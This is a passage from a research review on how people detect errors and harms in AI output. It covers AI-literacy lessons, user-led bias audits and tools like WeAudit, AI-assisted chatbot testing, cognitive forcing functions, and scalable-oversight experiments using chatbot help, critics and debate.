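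Rismani and colleagues expected the better-informed group to write letters with fewer errors, but its letters contained more errors per word, as counted by the grammar checker Grammarly. The difference was 0.67 standard deviations. If the error rates in both groups follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen letter from the better-informed group would have a higher error rate than one from the other group about 68% of the time. The better-informed group also accepted more faulty suggestions per word. The groups' letters did not differ significantly in relevance, flow or tone.

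One possible explanation is that understanding the assistant led people to trust it too much. The better-informed group did rate it as easier to use, but the difference was not significant after the researchers corrected for the number of opinions they had tested. Participants in both groups noticed that some suggestions contained errors, so the problem was not that one group was unaware of them.

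The groups differed in more than what they knew, and those differences could also explain the results. The longer video lasted almost nine minutes and the shorter one four. Native English speakers made up 66.7% of the group that saw the shorter video and 41.7% of the other. Rismani and colleagues found no sign that native language explained who accepted faulty suggestions. But the finished letters also contained people's own mistakes, and native language could easily matter more for those.

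The researchers counted errors in the letters to test a prediction they had stated, though the result went the opposite way. Their analysis of accepted suggestions is weaker evidence because it was exploratory and did not correct for running several tests. An eight-person pilot had also pointed in the other direction, with errors in 11% of the suggestions accepted by people who knew how the assistant worked and 22% of those accepted by the others.

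The experiment tested only one kind of error, verbs in the wrong form. Anyone fluent in English can spot these by reading closely, and knowing that a model predicts likely words doesn't help. That knowledge should matter more for invented citations. The experiment gives good reason to doubt that explaining a system makes people more careful in general, but it doesn't justify ending AI literacy teaching. It also leaves open whether an explanation helps people catch the errors it would lead them to expect.

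### Warning people about mistakes

A course could instead tell people that AI makes mistakes and show them examples. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) randomly assigned 36 final-year school students in Estonia to read one of two texts. One was a brief introduction to ChatGPT. The other, which took about four minutes to read, also explained how ChatGPT works, its limitations and how to use it wisely, with screenshots of its mistakes. The students then saw eight mathematics puzzles with ChatGPT's answers, four of them wrong, and decided whether to use each answer.

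| | Brief introduction | Full lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers that students rejected | 44.1% | 51.3% |
| Right answers that students rejected | 19.1% | 36.8% |
| Correct decisions overall | 62.5% | 57.2% |

Only the rise in rejected right answers was statistically significant. The lesson seems to have changed the students' response bias, making them more willing to object but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. If we treat each group as a single judge, d′ was about 0.7 without the lesson and 0.4 with it. Students who read the full lesson nonetheless felt better informed about how ChatGPT works and how to use it. The sample of 36 students may have been too small to detect a modest improvement in catching wrong answers.

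Urging people to be sceptical seems to have a similar weakness. TRR 318's *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI?* summarises experiments by Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau in which people classified images using AI advice that got worse over time. Calls for distrust did not improve their performance and tended to lower it.

Puppart and Aru cite two experiments in which short texts reduced over-reliance on AI. In the first, by Chun-Wei Chiang and Ming Yin (2021), the text warned that an AI performed worse on unfamiliar data. People can use such a warning to decide which outputs to doubt, whereas "AI can make mistakes" applies equally to all of them. But this difference can't fully explain why some texts work, because the second experiment, by Morrill and Noetel (2023), used a five-minute text on AI literacy, which also reduced the rejection of good advice. People may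 also treat the simulated systems in earlier experiments differently from a chatbot they know.

Specific warnings require someone to find out where a system fails and describe those failures in terms users understand. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that a score of 85% on MMLU, a widely used benchmark, means little to an everyday user. It suggests plain summaries of how a model is likely to perform, which could correct the kind of false expectations that Vafa and colleagues found. A summary saying that a model handles economics well but makes mistakes in basic arithmetic would be more useful than its average score, though it would need rewriting whenever the company changed the model.

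### Practising how to check

The most encouraging classroom result comes from a two-hour workshop for French pupils, typically aged 13 to 15, described in *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026). The pupils learned how language models work and fail, then practised in small groups. Each group received a goal and a prompt, predicted whether the prompt would produce a good answer, and tried it. They then judged the answer and either revised the prompt or asked the chatbot something else.

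Two days later, 76 of these pupils and 40 who hadn't attended the workshop used a chatbot to solve six science problems that the workshop hadn't covered. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and the pupils weren't told that half of the prompts left out information the chatbot needed.

| | No workshop | Workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted an incomplete prompt | 66.7% | 51.5% |
| Accepted a complete prompt | 79.2% | 74.4% |
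| Asked a follow-up question after using an incomplete prompt | 27.9% | 59.2% |
| Average final score (out of 20) | 10.3 | 11.4 |

Pupils from the workshop were also better at judging whether the chatbot's answers were correct. Unlike the Estonian students, they did not become significantly more likely to reject good output. They were only slightly better at telling complete prompts from incomplete ones, and that difference could have been due to chance. The clearest change was in what they did after an inadequate answer. Clerc and colleagues think the workshop helped pupils act on a problem once they had noticed it. This is useful to teach, since some of Dissanayake's programmers produced evidence of a defect and then did nothing about it.

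However, which classes attended depended on the school's timetable, and 27 pupils who had taken the workshop missed the test, so the groups may have differed in scientific ability or motivation. The workshop also didn't teach pupils to check facts against other sources, so we can't tell whether they would catch a well-written falsehood. The pupils' ratings of their own knowledge and attitudes did not predict their scores, which is another reason to distrust questionnaires.

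Asking people to judge an AI's reliability, without teaching them how, may achieve little. In *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems*, Sakamoto, Harada and Shimizu (2024) gave 20 physicians in Japan 20 written cases to diagnose, with three minutes for each. Every case came with an AI's list of ten possible diagnoses, and half of the lists did not include the right one. Ten of the physicians also had to say, for each case, whether they thought the right diagnosis was on the list, an exercise the researchers called trust calibration.

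The physicians who did the exercise diagnosed 41.5% of the cases correctly, compared with 46% for the others. The difference was not significant, and the researchers had chosen the sample size to detect a gain of 15 percentage points, so they could have missed a smaller benefit. The exercise may not have helped because the physicians received no feedback on their answers. They correctly doubted only 36 of the 100 lists that lacked the right diagnosis, and wrongly doubted 13 of the 100 that contained it, but they had no way to learn that they were too trusting.

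Physicians got 54.5% of diagnoses right when they had judged the list correctly and 20.8% when they had not. Good calibration may have led to more correct diagnoses, but the cause could easily run the other way, because a doctor who recognises appendicitis can see at once whether it is on the list.

### Learning from feedback and from heavy use

The physicians may have needed feedback. *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025) describes an experiment in which people judged whether a human or an AI had written each text. The researchers randomly assigned some to learn the answer immediately and others to wait until the end. Those who got immediate feedback learned to tell the two apart and to judge more accurately when they couldn't. Participants had started with mistaken ideas about how rigid and how readable AI writing is, which they could correct only by seeing the answers.

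Seeing their results may also explain why Dissanayake's programmers fixed more silent defects in the second round, though no group worked without that feedback for comparison. People rarely get such feedback in everyday use. Someone who accepts a false statement usually never learns that it was false, so another hundred conversations may teach them nothing about that kind of error.

Some people become very good at recognising AI writing just by working with it. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) hired nine freelancers to sort 60 articles, half of them written by GPT-4o. The four who did not use AI for writing flagged 57% of the AI articles but also about 52% of the human ones, little better than guessing, and rated their confidence at 4 out of 5. The five who often used AI for writing flagged 93% of the AI articles and 3% to 4% of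 the human ones. Over five such experiments, the majority vote of these five people was wrong about one of 300 articles.

The five judges had received no training or feedback from the researchers. But Russell and colleagues had first noticed one excellent judge, who edited AI text every day, and then recruited four more people with similar backgrounds. The five may owe their skill to professional editing or unusual talent as well as to heavy use of AI.

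Being able to recognise AI text probably would not help them find errors. They relied on words that AI overuses, such as "testament" and "crucial", and on formulaic structure and vaguely optimistic endings. These features are clues to who wrote a text but not to whether it is true, since an accurate AI article may have all of them and a plain sentence giving the wrong drug dose has none. Recognising AI text can help a teacher or an editor decide what to check, but a person overseeing a chatbot already knows where the text came from.

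Frequent use of AI for multistep tasks gave Dissanayake's participants no measurable advantage in finding its mistakes either.

Skill gained from heavy use can also be specific to a particular model. One of Russell's five heavy users caught 87% of GPT-4o's articles but only 17% of those by OpenAI's later model o1-pro. Another, who had never used Anthropic's Claude and relied heavily on typical AI vocabulary, did worse when the AI articles came from Claude. That person also wrongly flagged 30% of the human articles in that batch, after flagging none in the first batch. People who learn a model's errors from experience could run into the same problem after an update.

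### Teenagers as auditors

Several researchers have taught teenagers a different task, searching for unknown problems. *Learning AI Auditing* (Morales-Navarro, Gan and colleagues, 2025) provides the best comparison with experts. In a two-week workshop, 14 teenagers aged 14 and 15 audited the image model behind TikTok's filters, which can redraw a person's photograph to match a description such as "a senator with friends".

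The workshop followed the steps of a professional audit. The teenagers formed a hypothesis, chose inputs to test it, ran the tests, analysed the results and reported them. Their hypothesis was that the model reinforced gender and racial stereotypes, and they tested it by trying 25 occupations on the same set of faces. They analysed the images for 13 of the occupations in small groups, and the researchers analysed the same images separately.

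| What the images showed | Teenagers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Carpenters who looked masculine | 91.7% | 94% |
| Rappers who looked masculine | 96% | 96% |
| Fast food workers who looked feminine | 80% | 75% |
| Priests who looked masculine | 100% | 83% |

The two analyses mostly agree on the direction of the bias, though the figure for priests shows that the exact percentage for a group could be quite inaccurate. The teenagers also found a way to make their judgements more consistent. One objected that "older" was subjective, and another proposed counting images with wrinkles and grey hair. The researchers used the same two signs in their own analysis.

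Five of the six groups of teenagers reported changes in age. Nobody had planned to study age, and Morales-Navarro and colleagues say professional audits rarely do. The researchers counted age changes in about 47% of the images and race changes in 13%, so the teenagers had noticed the more frequent effect. Only two groups mentioned race, although the model appeared to change the person's race in 60% of the images of rappers.

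This is good evidence that beginners can carry out a sound audit with considerable help. Researchers designed the steps and stayed in the room, and one suggested that a participant count changes instead of only describing them. The researchers checked the teenagers' data but did not run a separate audit, so we can't tell from the comparison what professionals would have found by choosing other occupations or faces.

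The evidence for shorter lessons is weaker. Solyst, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Youth AI Auditing*, asked 17 teenagers to "break" three AI tools before and after a 15-minute lesson on bias. The teenagers' hypotheses were more developed afterwards, but the first round of practice could also explain this, since no group practised without the lesson. In an earlier two-week workshop described by Morales-Navarro (2024), 13 teenagers audited one another's machine learning projects. In interviews afterwards, all of them identified biases and suggested possible causes in the data or design.

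### How much expertise can a short course replace?

Teaching people the subject is the slowest option, and a few hours of lessons can't cover much of it. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with online crowd workers on decisions about tutoring. The tutors were less likely to follow wrong AI suggestions on average and in three of the four conditions with AI advice. In the fourth, where the AI gave only written reasoning with its suggestion, the two groups did not differ significantly. Tutors may differ from crowd workers in motivation as well as knowledge, but the result is consistent with those for Dissanayake's programmers and the radiologists, where more experienced people usually resisted errors better.

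When the Estonian students rejected one of ChatGPT's wrong answers, they had to choose from four others. Across both groups, they did this 69 times and chose correctly 22 times (32%), compared with the 25% expected from guessing. A general four-minute lesson can teach people to be suspicious, but not the mathematics they need to solve the puzzle. Suspicion is still useful if they can take doubtful answers to someone who knows more and don't raise so many false alarms that nobody listens.

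Subject knowledge and a course in AI together do not guarantee good oversight either. The doctors in the ChatGPT trial had both, and those who received flawed advice still did worse than those who received sound advice.

Of all that an expert knows, a short course can best teach testing methods. The French pupils learned to follow up on a poor answer, and the teenage auditors learned to test one input on many faces and count the results. Such methods apply to many subjects, and beginners can use them immediately. Feedback has also made people better at recognising AI writing. A course could use feedback to teach people to spot errors, by planting errors in realistic outputs and revealing them after each attempt. An employer legally required to train its overseers could also use planted errors to measure their hit rate and false alarm rate before and after the course.

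Researchers know little about how long the benefits last. Clerc and colleagues tested their pupils after two days, while Rismani's and Puppart's participants went straight from the lesson to the task. The habit of asking a follow-up question could fade within weeks, especially if the chatbot is usually right and the question seldom reveals a mistake. A follow-up test after six months, on a newer model with different weaknesses, would show whether people had learned how to check answers or only the faults of the system they practised on.

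## Which tools and workflows help users evaluate AI?

People who learn a testing method in a course may forget it by the time they need it. Software can instead guide them through the method as they work, for example by showing two outputs side by side or by asking what they think before revealing the AI's answer.

### Helping people search for harm

In *WeAudit*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2025) first watched 11 people look for harmful bias in Stable Diffusion, a model that turns written descriptions into pictures. All of them struggled to explain what was harmful and why, even when they sensed that something was wrong. One noticed that pictures of "poor people" all showed the same style of dress but couldn't say why this was a problem. Only one participant drew on personal experience before the researchers suggested it. Seven practitioners who had involved users in testing AI products said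 they needed to know what the user saw, why it seemed harmful, and to whom.

The researchers then built WeAudit, a website that supports each step of an audit. A user can enter two prompts and see both sets of pictures side by side, and a sidebar keeps earlier results. Users who don't know where to start can open any of 50 examples that the researchers drew from expert audits. Each example explains why the pictures could be harmful and suggests thinking of prompts that might cause similar harm to the user or people they care about. Another display shows which groups and types of harm other users have covered most and least.

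To report a problem, the user describes what they observed, why it could be harmful and to whom, and what the pictures would look like without the problem. They can also tick a box if the report concerns their own identity. Other people can discuss the report in a forum or assess it in a short survey.

Deng and colleagues tried the tool with 45 students at a US university. The study lasted three weeks, but the auditing session took only 40 minutes, and using the forum after that was optional. The students wrote 164 reports, 74% of which compared the results of different prompts. One participant from Pakistan at first saw nothing wrong with pictures of "Pakistani people", then noticed that they were of much lower quality than pictures of "Indian people".

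In the forum, 17 students left 62 comments on 43 reports. Seven of the nine most frequent commenters had submitted only one or two reports, so a platform that counted only reports would undervalue their contributions.

Ten practitioners who evaluate AI systems at work then read the reports. All found the reports informative and could imagine using the side-by-side comparison when they involve users in testing. But the reports were about someone else's product, so the practitioners didn't have to act on them.

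The study had no control group searching for harm with an ordinary interface, so we can't tell how many of the 164 reports people would have produced without the tool. It also had no professional testers audit the same model. Students who viewed more worked examples submitted more reports for each prompt they tried (a correlation of 0.77), but many of their reports were close variations on the examples. One student read about "professional" and "unprofessional" hairstyles and then reported on "professional" and "unprofessional" headshots. The display of neglected topics also had limited success, as race and gender still accounted for 69% of the tags for affected groups.

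### Is the bias real?

For the verification step, 84 crowd workers assessed the students' reports. On average, about 80% of those who read a report understood why its writer found the output harmful. When they didn't, the most common reason was unclear writing. In a few cases, every researcher understood the harm but most of the crowd workers did not. Deng and colleagues suspect that these reports came from members of marginalised groups that had few members among the crowd workers.

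This kind of verification shows whether a report makes sense, but a sensible report can still describe a coincidence. Suppose a model produces a poor picture 30% of the time, regardless of nationality, and a user compares six pictures for each of two nationalities. In about 11% of such comparisons, one set will contain at least three more poor pictures than the other. The students tried about five sets of prompts for each report. Someone who makes five of these comparisons has about a 44% chance of seeing a gap that large at least once, even though the model treats both nationalities the same.

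A user who suspects that nationality affects the pictures an AI generates can check by generating another 50 for each prompt and counting again. Forming that suspicion is the part that is hard to automate, so a button that repeats the test would be useful in a tool like WeAudit. Its results would not depend on how many other people recognise the harm.

### From a few labels to a whole system

IndieLabel, which Lam and colleagues presented in 2022, helped one person audit a system on a much larger scale. *Whose Knowledge Counts?* (2026), a study of auditing tools for educators in Hawai‘i, cites it as an example of software that helps users audit a toxicity classifier, a program that judges whether online comments are abusive.

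The user first labels a small number of comments. The tool then predicts how that person would label the rest, using collaborative filtering, a technique that film recommendation services also use. It finds people whose past judgements resemble the user's, on the assumption that they will agree on other comments too. The tool compares these predictions with the classifier's judgements and shows the user where they differ, so the user can investigate and write a report.

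The user still has to read the comments, because the predictions can be wrong. Suppose the user disagrees with the classifier about 500 of 10,000 comments, and the software predicts the user's yes-or-no label correctly 80% of the time. It will find 400 of those disagreements but also report 1,900 false ones, so only about 17% of the disagreements it reports will be real. Predictions may be worst for people whose views few others share, although an audit may need their views most.

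In this work, lay users found biases that nobody had flagged. *MonitrLLM* (2026) credits it with showing that people without technical training can lead an audit of a whole system if software helps them form hypotheses, collect evidence and report it. The method suits a classifier, which gives every comment a comparable label, but a chatbot's answers are harder to compare. MonitrLLM, a newer tool for language models, instead collects people's everyday conversations with these models and records what each person wanted and whether they felt they got it.

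### Adding AI assistants

*Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026) provided the comparison that the WeAudit study lacked. In the study, 71 students, most with no experience of this kind of testing, looked for failures in a shopping chatbot for 12 minutes without help and 12 minutes with three AI assistants. One assistant suggested test messages, another flagged possible failures in the finished conversation, and the third drafted the report. About half of the students worked without help first.

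| | Without assistants | With assistants |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of a student's attempts that exposed a failure | 4.0% | 14.2% |
| Attempts that exposed a failure, all students together | 11 of 248 | 51 of 310 |
| Different testing strategies per student | 2.5 | 3.3 |
| Different types of failure targeted per student | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| Attempts the student rated high or critical in severity | 14% | 43% |
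| Median length of a report | 16 words | 52 words |

Thirty students had a higher success rate with the assistants, six had a lower one, and 35 found no failures with or without them. Each student also tried more strategies with the assistants, but the group covered every strategy and type of failure even without them. A company with one tester may therefore gain more variety from the assistants' suggestions than a company with 71 testers.

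The higher success rate is less certain than it looks because the students decided whether an attempt had exposed a failure. No expert judged the same conversations without knowing which ones had involved assistants. The assistants may have helped students find more failures, or they may have persuaded students to call more responses failures, which would be a change in response bias in signal detection terms.

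The flagging assistant reported a failure in 275 of the 310 assisted attempts. For these, students chose the same failure category as the assistant 96% of the time and the same severity 81% of the time. Yet they counted only 51 attempts as chatbot failures, so they did not always agree that the chatbot had failed even when they chose the same label. If their final verdicts were right, at most 19% of the assistant's flags were correct, whereas if the assistant was right, the students rejected most of the failures it showed them.

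The longer reports were not necessarily more thoughtful either. Of the 160 reports that an assistant drafted, students submitted 150 unchanged. One student said that with AI, "i didn't spend much time actually thinking about it."

The assistants were most useful to people who had run out of ideas. In the survey, 24 students said the suggestions led them to approaches they might not have thought of. Some also valued the flags for pointing out problems they had overlooked. But ten students thought their own messages were more creative or effective, and six noticed that the suggestions had influenced or narrowed what they wrote later.

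In the assisted session, the assistant's messages exposed a failure 19.1% of the time and the students' own messages did so 12.9% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance. In the session without assistants, the students' own messages had exposed a failure only 4.4% of the time. Their rate may have risen because they learned from the suggestions, or because the flags changed what they counted as a failure.

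Park and colleagues distinguish between giving people material to reason with and doing part of the reasoning for them. A user who is given a suggested test still has to decide whether to try it and how to interpret the response, but a user who is given a verdict or report only has to approve it, which makes automation bias more likely. The company could keep the benefit of the flags by hiding them until the student had recorded a verdict. The student could then review any disagreement, and the company would have two judgements that were at least partly independent.

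### What companies do with the reports

Reports from users help little if the product team can't act on them. Deng, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice*, interviewed 12 practitioners from nine technology companies who had involved users in testing AI products. Some said users had misunderstood the task or left out details the team needed to act.

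The companies may be partly at fault. Five practitioners wanted people from different fields to design the tasks together, because most of their teams left this to engineers with no training in research on people. Eight wanted to give users more guidance, but six feared that too much guidance would make users think like the company's own staff. A question such as "is this output biased against women?" helps users get started but also steers them toward a particular problem. WeAudit's worked examples had the same drawback.

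Combining reports was also difficult. Companies that pay people to label data often discard the judgements of someone who disagrees with everyone else. One practitioner pointed out that in an audit, that dissenter, "number 39", may be the only person who recognises an offence.

All 12 practitioners also said they needed clear figures to persuade managers and colleagues. When one practitioner could offer only "a complex story", a product manager called it "distracting and counterproductive". Yet five had involved users partly because direct quotations helped them get colleagues to take a problem seriously. Repeating a user's test could satisfy both needs without the company having to count how many users were offended. A result such as "the fault appeared in 40 of 50 trials" would be a clear figure, and the team would learn from the user's explanation why the fault matters.

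Better software won't help if the company doesn't want to hear about problems. Six practitioners mentioned the risk of bad publicity, and eight said their companies would put some users' concerns ahead of others'. One expected the business team to favour a large group from a major research institute over a single person from a community college. In the later WeAudit interviews, practitioners liked seeing comments that expressed surprise because they could use them to judge which problems might attract attention on social media. This could get a serious problem addressed sooner, but it could also delay work on harms that affect few people or no longer surprise anyone.

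The four practitioners who examined the 2026 experiment's results had more technical requests. They wanted to see how many tests had found nothing and to rerun a successful test after a repair. One asked when the assistant that suggested tests was last updated. Such records matter because a fall in reported failures can mean that the chatbot has improved or that a new version of the flagging assistant is less sensitive. Running both versions of the assistant on saved conversations would distinguish between these explanations.

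### Dividing the work between experts, users and models

For judging a given output, Szymanski and colleagues propose a workflow that brings in experts, lay users and language models at different stages.

| When | Who | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Before anyone sees an output | Domain experts | Write detailed criteria based on professional standards |
| Before anyone sees an output | Language models | Draft basic checks that an answer meets the request, and help people turn vague wishes into testable criteria |
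| After outputs exist | Lay users | Comment on clarity, format, tone and gaps during ordinary usability testing |
| After outputs exist, if the budget allows | Domain experts | Mark errors, omissions and faulty reasoning |

Experts and models first work from the request alone, without seeing any outputs, which guards against criteria drift. When experts later read outputs, they annotate faults instead of giving quick scores. Lay users comment while they are already testing the product, so collecting their views takes little extra effort.

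Szymanski and colleagues base this division on their study of the criteria that each group wrote. The study is reasonable evidence that the groups notice different things, but not that the workflow leads to better evaluations. They acknowledge that nobody has tried the workflow in practice and that they did not test whether the criteria produce more reliable scores. A direct test would give two teams with different workflows the same budget and the same outputs with planted errors, then count the errors each team found.

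Some of the study's results also support changing details of the workflow. The experts' second stage is optional, but dietitians wrote more criteria about safety after reading answers than before, so skipping that stage to save money could be risky. Lay users, by contrast, wrote an average of 5.4 criteria about dietary information before reading any answers and 2.4 afterwards. They may have been avoiding repetition, but the researchers suggest that seeing an output can narrow people's attention. Asking lay users what they need before showing them an answer would take a few minutes and might capture requirements they would otherwise forget.

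The staged workflow also leaves little room for users to identify harms, which they did in WeAudit as well as noticing awkward formatting. A student who notices that a model draws people of one nationality badly has found a harm rather than a presentation problem. An organisation that adopted the workflow would still need a separate way for users to search for unknown problems.

*Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026) followed a team developing a chatbot with the help of teaching experts. When the experts tried the chatbot after setting their criteria, they found usability problems but made no major changes to the structure of the criteria. This fits the idea that experts can set most of their standards in advance, though it is only one team. The developers then combined the experts' ratings with their own judgement and scores from an AI judge,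 which were not always consistent.

The developers gave more weight to criteria that separated the models they were comparing. This is sensible when choosing a model, but it can hide a weakness that all the models share. If every model ignores a student's misunderstanding, a criterion that tests for this won't help the team choose between them, even though the failure may be the best reason not to release any of them.

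### Making people think before they accept

A user who has good criteria may still approve an answer without applying them. Cognitive forcing functions are design features that interrupt this behavior. The software might prompt people to commit to an answer before seeing the AI's, or withhold some information until they have thought about the problem.

The evidence for these designs is mixed. According to the research summary in *AI Watchdog* (2026), they have reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations when people make a single decision. However, three such designs failed to reduce the influence of AI recommendations on 373 people judging the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. The designs failed most clearly with participants who least enjoyed effortful thinking, who may most need the interruption.

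In five studies with 731 people, explanations reduced over-reliance on AI only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem alone. For example, an AI that draws its route through a maze gives people a quick way to check it, because following a route is easier than finding one. A written argument that a medicine is safe doesn't save effort in this way if the reader has to research every claim. *AI Watchdog* also cites a design for data analysis that made it easier for users to check and correct the results by dividing the work into steps and assumptions they could edit.

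*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested questions that prompt people to reflect on an AI's plan. In an online experiment, 214 people reviewed plans and drafts for five writing tasks, such as summarising a news article. Three of the plans contained a planted error, which carried over into the draft. Before giving their final judgement, one group had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan. A second group considered what would happen if an important step changed or failed, a third did both exercises, and a fourth only clicked to proceed.

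The group that looked for assumptions accepted faulty work least often, and the group that considered changes accepted it most often. The difference between those two groups was statistically significant, but neither differed significantly from the people who just clicked, so the study doesn't establish that either question is better than no question.

In a second analysis, which adjusted for differences between tasks and participants, the question about assumptions was associated with less accurate feedback than no question, with odds of a correct response about 55% lower. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that this question reduced over-reliance most effectively, but their two analyses gave opposite results, so a company should test the question on its own users before relying on it.

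Participants' opinions were again a poor guide to what worked. They considered the question about changes more helpful, although the group that answered it accepted the most faulty work. The groups reported similar mental effort overall. In earlier research described by Ghosh and colleagues, people often found the designs that reduced over-reliance most to be frustrating or cumbersome, so a company that removed every unpopular step could easily remove effective ones.

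Even a design that works may take too much time to use everywhere. In the invented example from the start of this reference, a user with a hit rate of 30% catches 15 of the 50 faults in 1,000 outputs. If committing to an answer first raised the hit rate to 50%, the user would catch ten more. At two extra minutes per output, this would add about 33 hours of work, or more than three hours for each additional fault. If the software could pick out 100 outputs that contained half of the faults, using the design only on those would catch five more faults in 200 extra minutes, or 40 minutes each. Finding those 100 outputs would be difficult, because a confident wrong answer may look no riskier than a correct one.

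Committing to an answer before seeing the AI's also depends on the user having some basis for one. A bookkeeper who estimates a total first will notice if the AI's figure is ten times larger. Someone who doesn't know whether two medicines are safe together can only guess, and if the AI's answer differs, they have little reason to trust either one.

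## Can AI assistance let non-experts judge work beyond their knowledge?

Someone who can't tell whether an AI is right that two medicines are safe together might ask another AI to help them judge the answer. Researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for the problem of how weaker judges can supervise a stronger system, even one that knows more than they do. The helper may be as unreliable as the system under review, and may even be the same model, so the judge has to get useful information from a source they can't fully trust.

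This is hard to test on a system that surpasses every human, because nobody could mark the results. In 2021, Ajeya Cotra proposed an experiment called sandwiching that avoids this problem. Researchers choose a task on which a model is more capable than ordinary people but less capable than experts. Non-experts then try to get the right answers with the model's help but without help from experts, who mark the results at the end.

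Sandwiching is the cleanest way to compare lay and expert judgement because everyone answers the same kind of question and is scored against the same answer key. It gives separate scores for non-experts alone, non-experts with AI help, and experts. If these are 50%, 70% and 90%, the help has closed half the gap between non-experts and experts.

### Asking the model questions

The simplest form of help is a conversation. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022), ten people answered multiple-choice questions with a chatbot's help. Five worked on exam questions from the MMLU benchmark. The other five answered questions about stories of about 5,000 words and had five minutes per question, which was too little time to read the story. Participants could question the chatbot however they liked and learned the right answer after each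 question.

On the exam questions, people averaged 57.2% alone and 75.4% with the chatbot, while the model scored at most 65.6% by itself. On the stories, people averaged 48.6% alone and 76.8% with the chatbot, while the model scored 66.9%. Participants found it useful to ask for facts and definitions before asking for an answer. Some put each option to the chatbot as a separate true-or-false question, starting a new conversation each time to check whether its answers contradicted each other. With the stories, they asked for quotations and searched the text for them.

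The experiment was small, and Bowman and colleagues left out the best participant on each task, who had scored 84% and 89% alone and so was hardly a non-expert. They also took the expert scores from earlier publications instead of testing experts. AI assistance made participants' calibration worse on the exam questions. Their average confidence rose from 54% to 80%, and the typical gap between confidence and accuracy doubled from 6 to 12 percentage points.

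### Asking a model to find faults

A critic model can search another model's answer for errors so that the person doesn't have to. The critic, which may be another copy of the model that wrote the answer, lists possible faults. The person checks each one and then decides whether to accept the answer. In the full version of the method, people also rate the critic's objections, and developers use those ratings to train a better critic.

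Checking an objection can be much easier than thinking of it. In Dissanayake's experiment, 11 of 12 people missed the case of two back-to-back classes. A critic could have suggested testing that case, and anyone could have run the test. But a critic can raise a false objection, and a person who doesn't know the subject may believe it.

How the assistant presents its help also matters. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), an AI assistant made people more accurate overall at checking facts. People relied on it too much when it displayed its explanation, confidence and verdict, but trusted it more appropriately when it showed only search results and evidence.

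A larger study, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), suggests that AI assistance can hide the errors it is supposed to reveal. The researchers collected 35,613 judgements from 416 online raters on tasks such as recognising an unsafe plan by an AI agent. They took the most common answer from three raters as the human verdict. One assistant offered up to three possible answers with reasons. Another divided the problem into parts and filled in those it was confident about.

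| | No help | Candidate answers | Divided problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts overall | 62.5% | 61.7% | 64.5% |
| Correct where the first assistant's model was wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% | |
| Correct where the second assistant's model was wrong | 36.2% | | 21.8% |

Overall accuracy barely changed, but people with help were right much less often on the questions the model got wrong. Those are the only questions on which a human check can improve on the model. Shi and colleagues caution that their comparison does not establish that the help caused the difference. But we would expect this pattern if people adopted the model's mistakes along with its correct answers.

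Unaided people were right and the model was wrong on 12.7% of the questions, so a perfect method for choosing between their answers would have raised accuracy from the model's 65.3% to 78.0%. The methods Shi and colleagues tried achieved little of this gain on average.

### Letting two models argue

In debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two equally capable models defend opposite answers. They argue back and forth over several rounds, and then a judge decides. The judge doesn't have to find every flaw because each debater has a reason to point out the other's.

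*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) tested this mainly with human debaters, most of them from New York University's debate team. The questions were about science fiction stories that the debaters had read and the judge had not. Debaters could show the judge short quotations, which the software certified as genuine. For comparison, some judges questioned a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after questioning one adviser.

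When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate lost its advantage, and judges scored 78% with debate and 80% with one adviser. GPT-4 chose its quotations poorly and often repeated them. It was also bad at defending wrong answers, so judges could more easily see through it when it acted as a dishonest adviser.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) got better results from AI debaters by generating 16 versions of each argument and using the most persuasive. Human judges answering questions about stories they couldn't see scored 60% without help, 78% with one AI adviser and 88% with a debate.

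The table shows how much of the gap between non-experts and experts each kind of help closed. For Michael's judges, the score without help is the 50% expected from guessing between two answers.

| Study and type of help | Without help | With help | Expert benchmark | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowman and colleagues: chatbot, exam questions | 57.2% | 75.4% | 90.0% | 55% |
| Bowman and colleagues: chatbot, timed reading | 48.6% | 76.8% | 93.5% | 63% |
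| Michael and colleagues: one human adviser | 50% | 74% | 92.5% | 56% |
| Michael and colleagues: human debate | 50% | 84% | 92.5% | 80% |
| Khan and colleagues: one AI adviser | 60% | 78% | at least 89% | at most 62% |
| Khan and colleagues: AI debate | 60% | 88% | at least 89% | at most 97% |

The 97% figure is probably too high, because the 89% benchmark comes from a harder set of questions. If people who could read the story would have scored 95% on Khan's questions, debate closed 80% of the gap.

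In the debate studies, an "expert" was also only someone who had access to the story. A well-chosen quotation can make up for not having read a story, but not for lacking a dietitian's training. The single adviser was a weak baseline for debate because it was wrong half of the time. Real models are right far more than half of the time on many tasks, so a useful oversight method has to do better than simply trusting the model.

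### What the judges already knew

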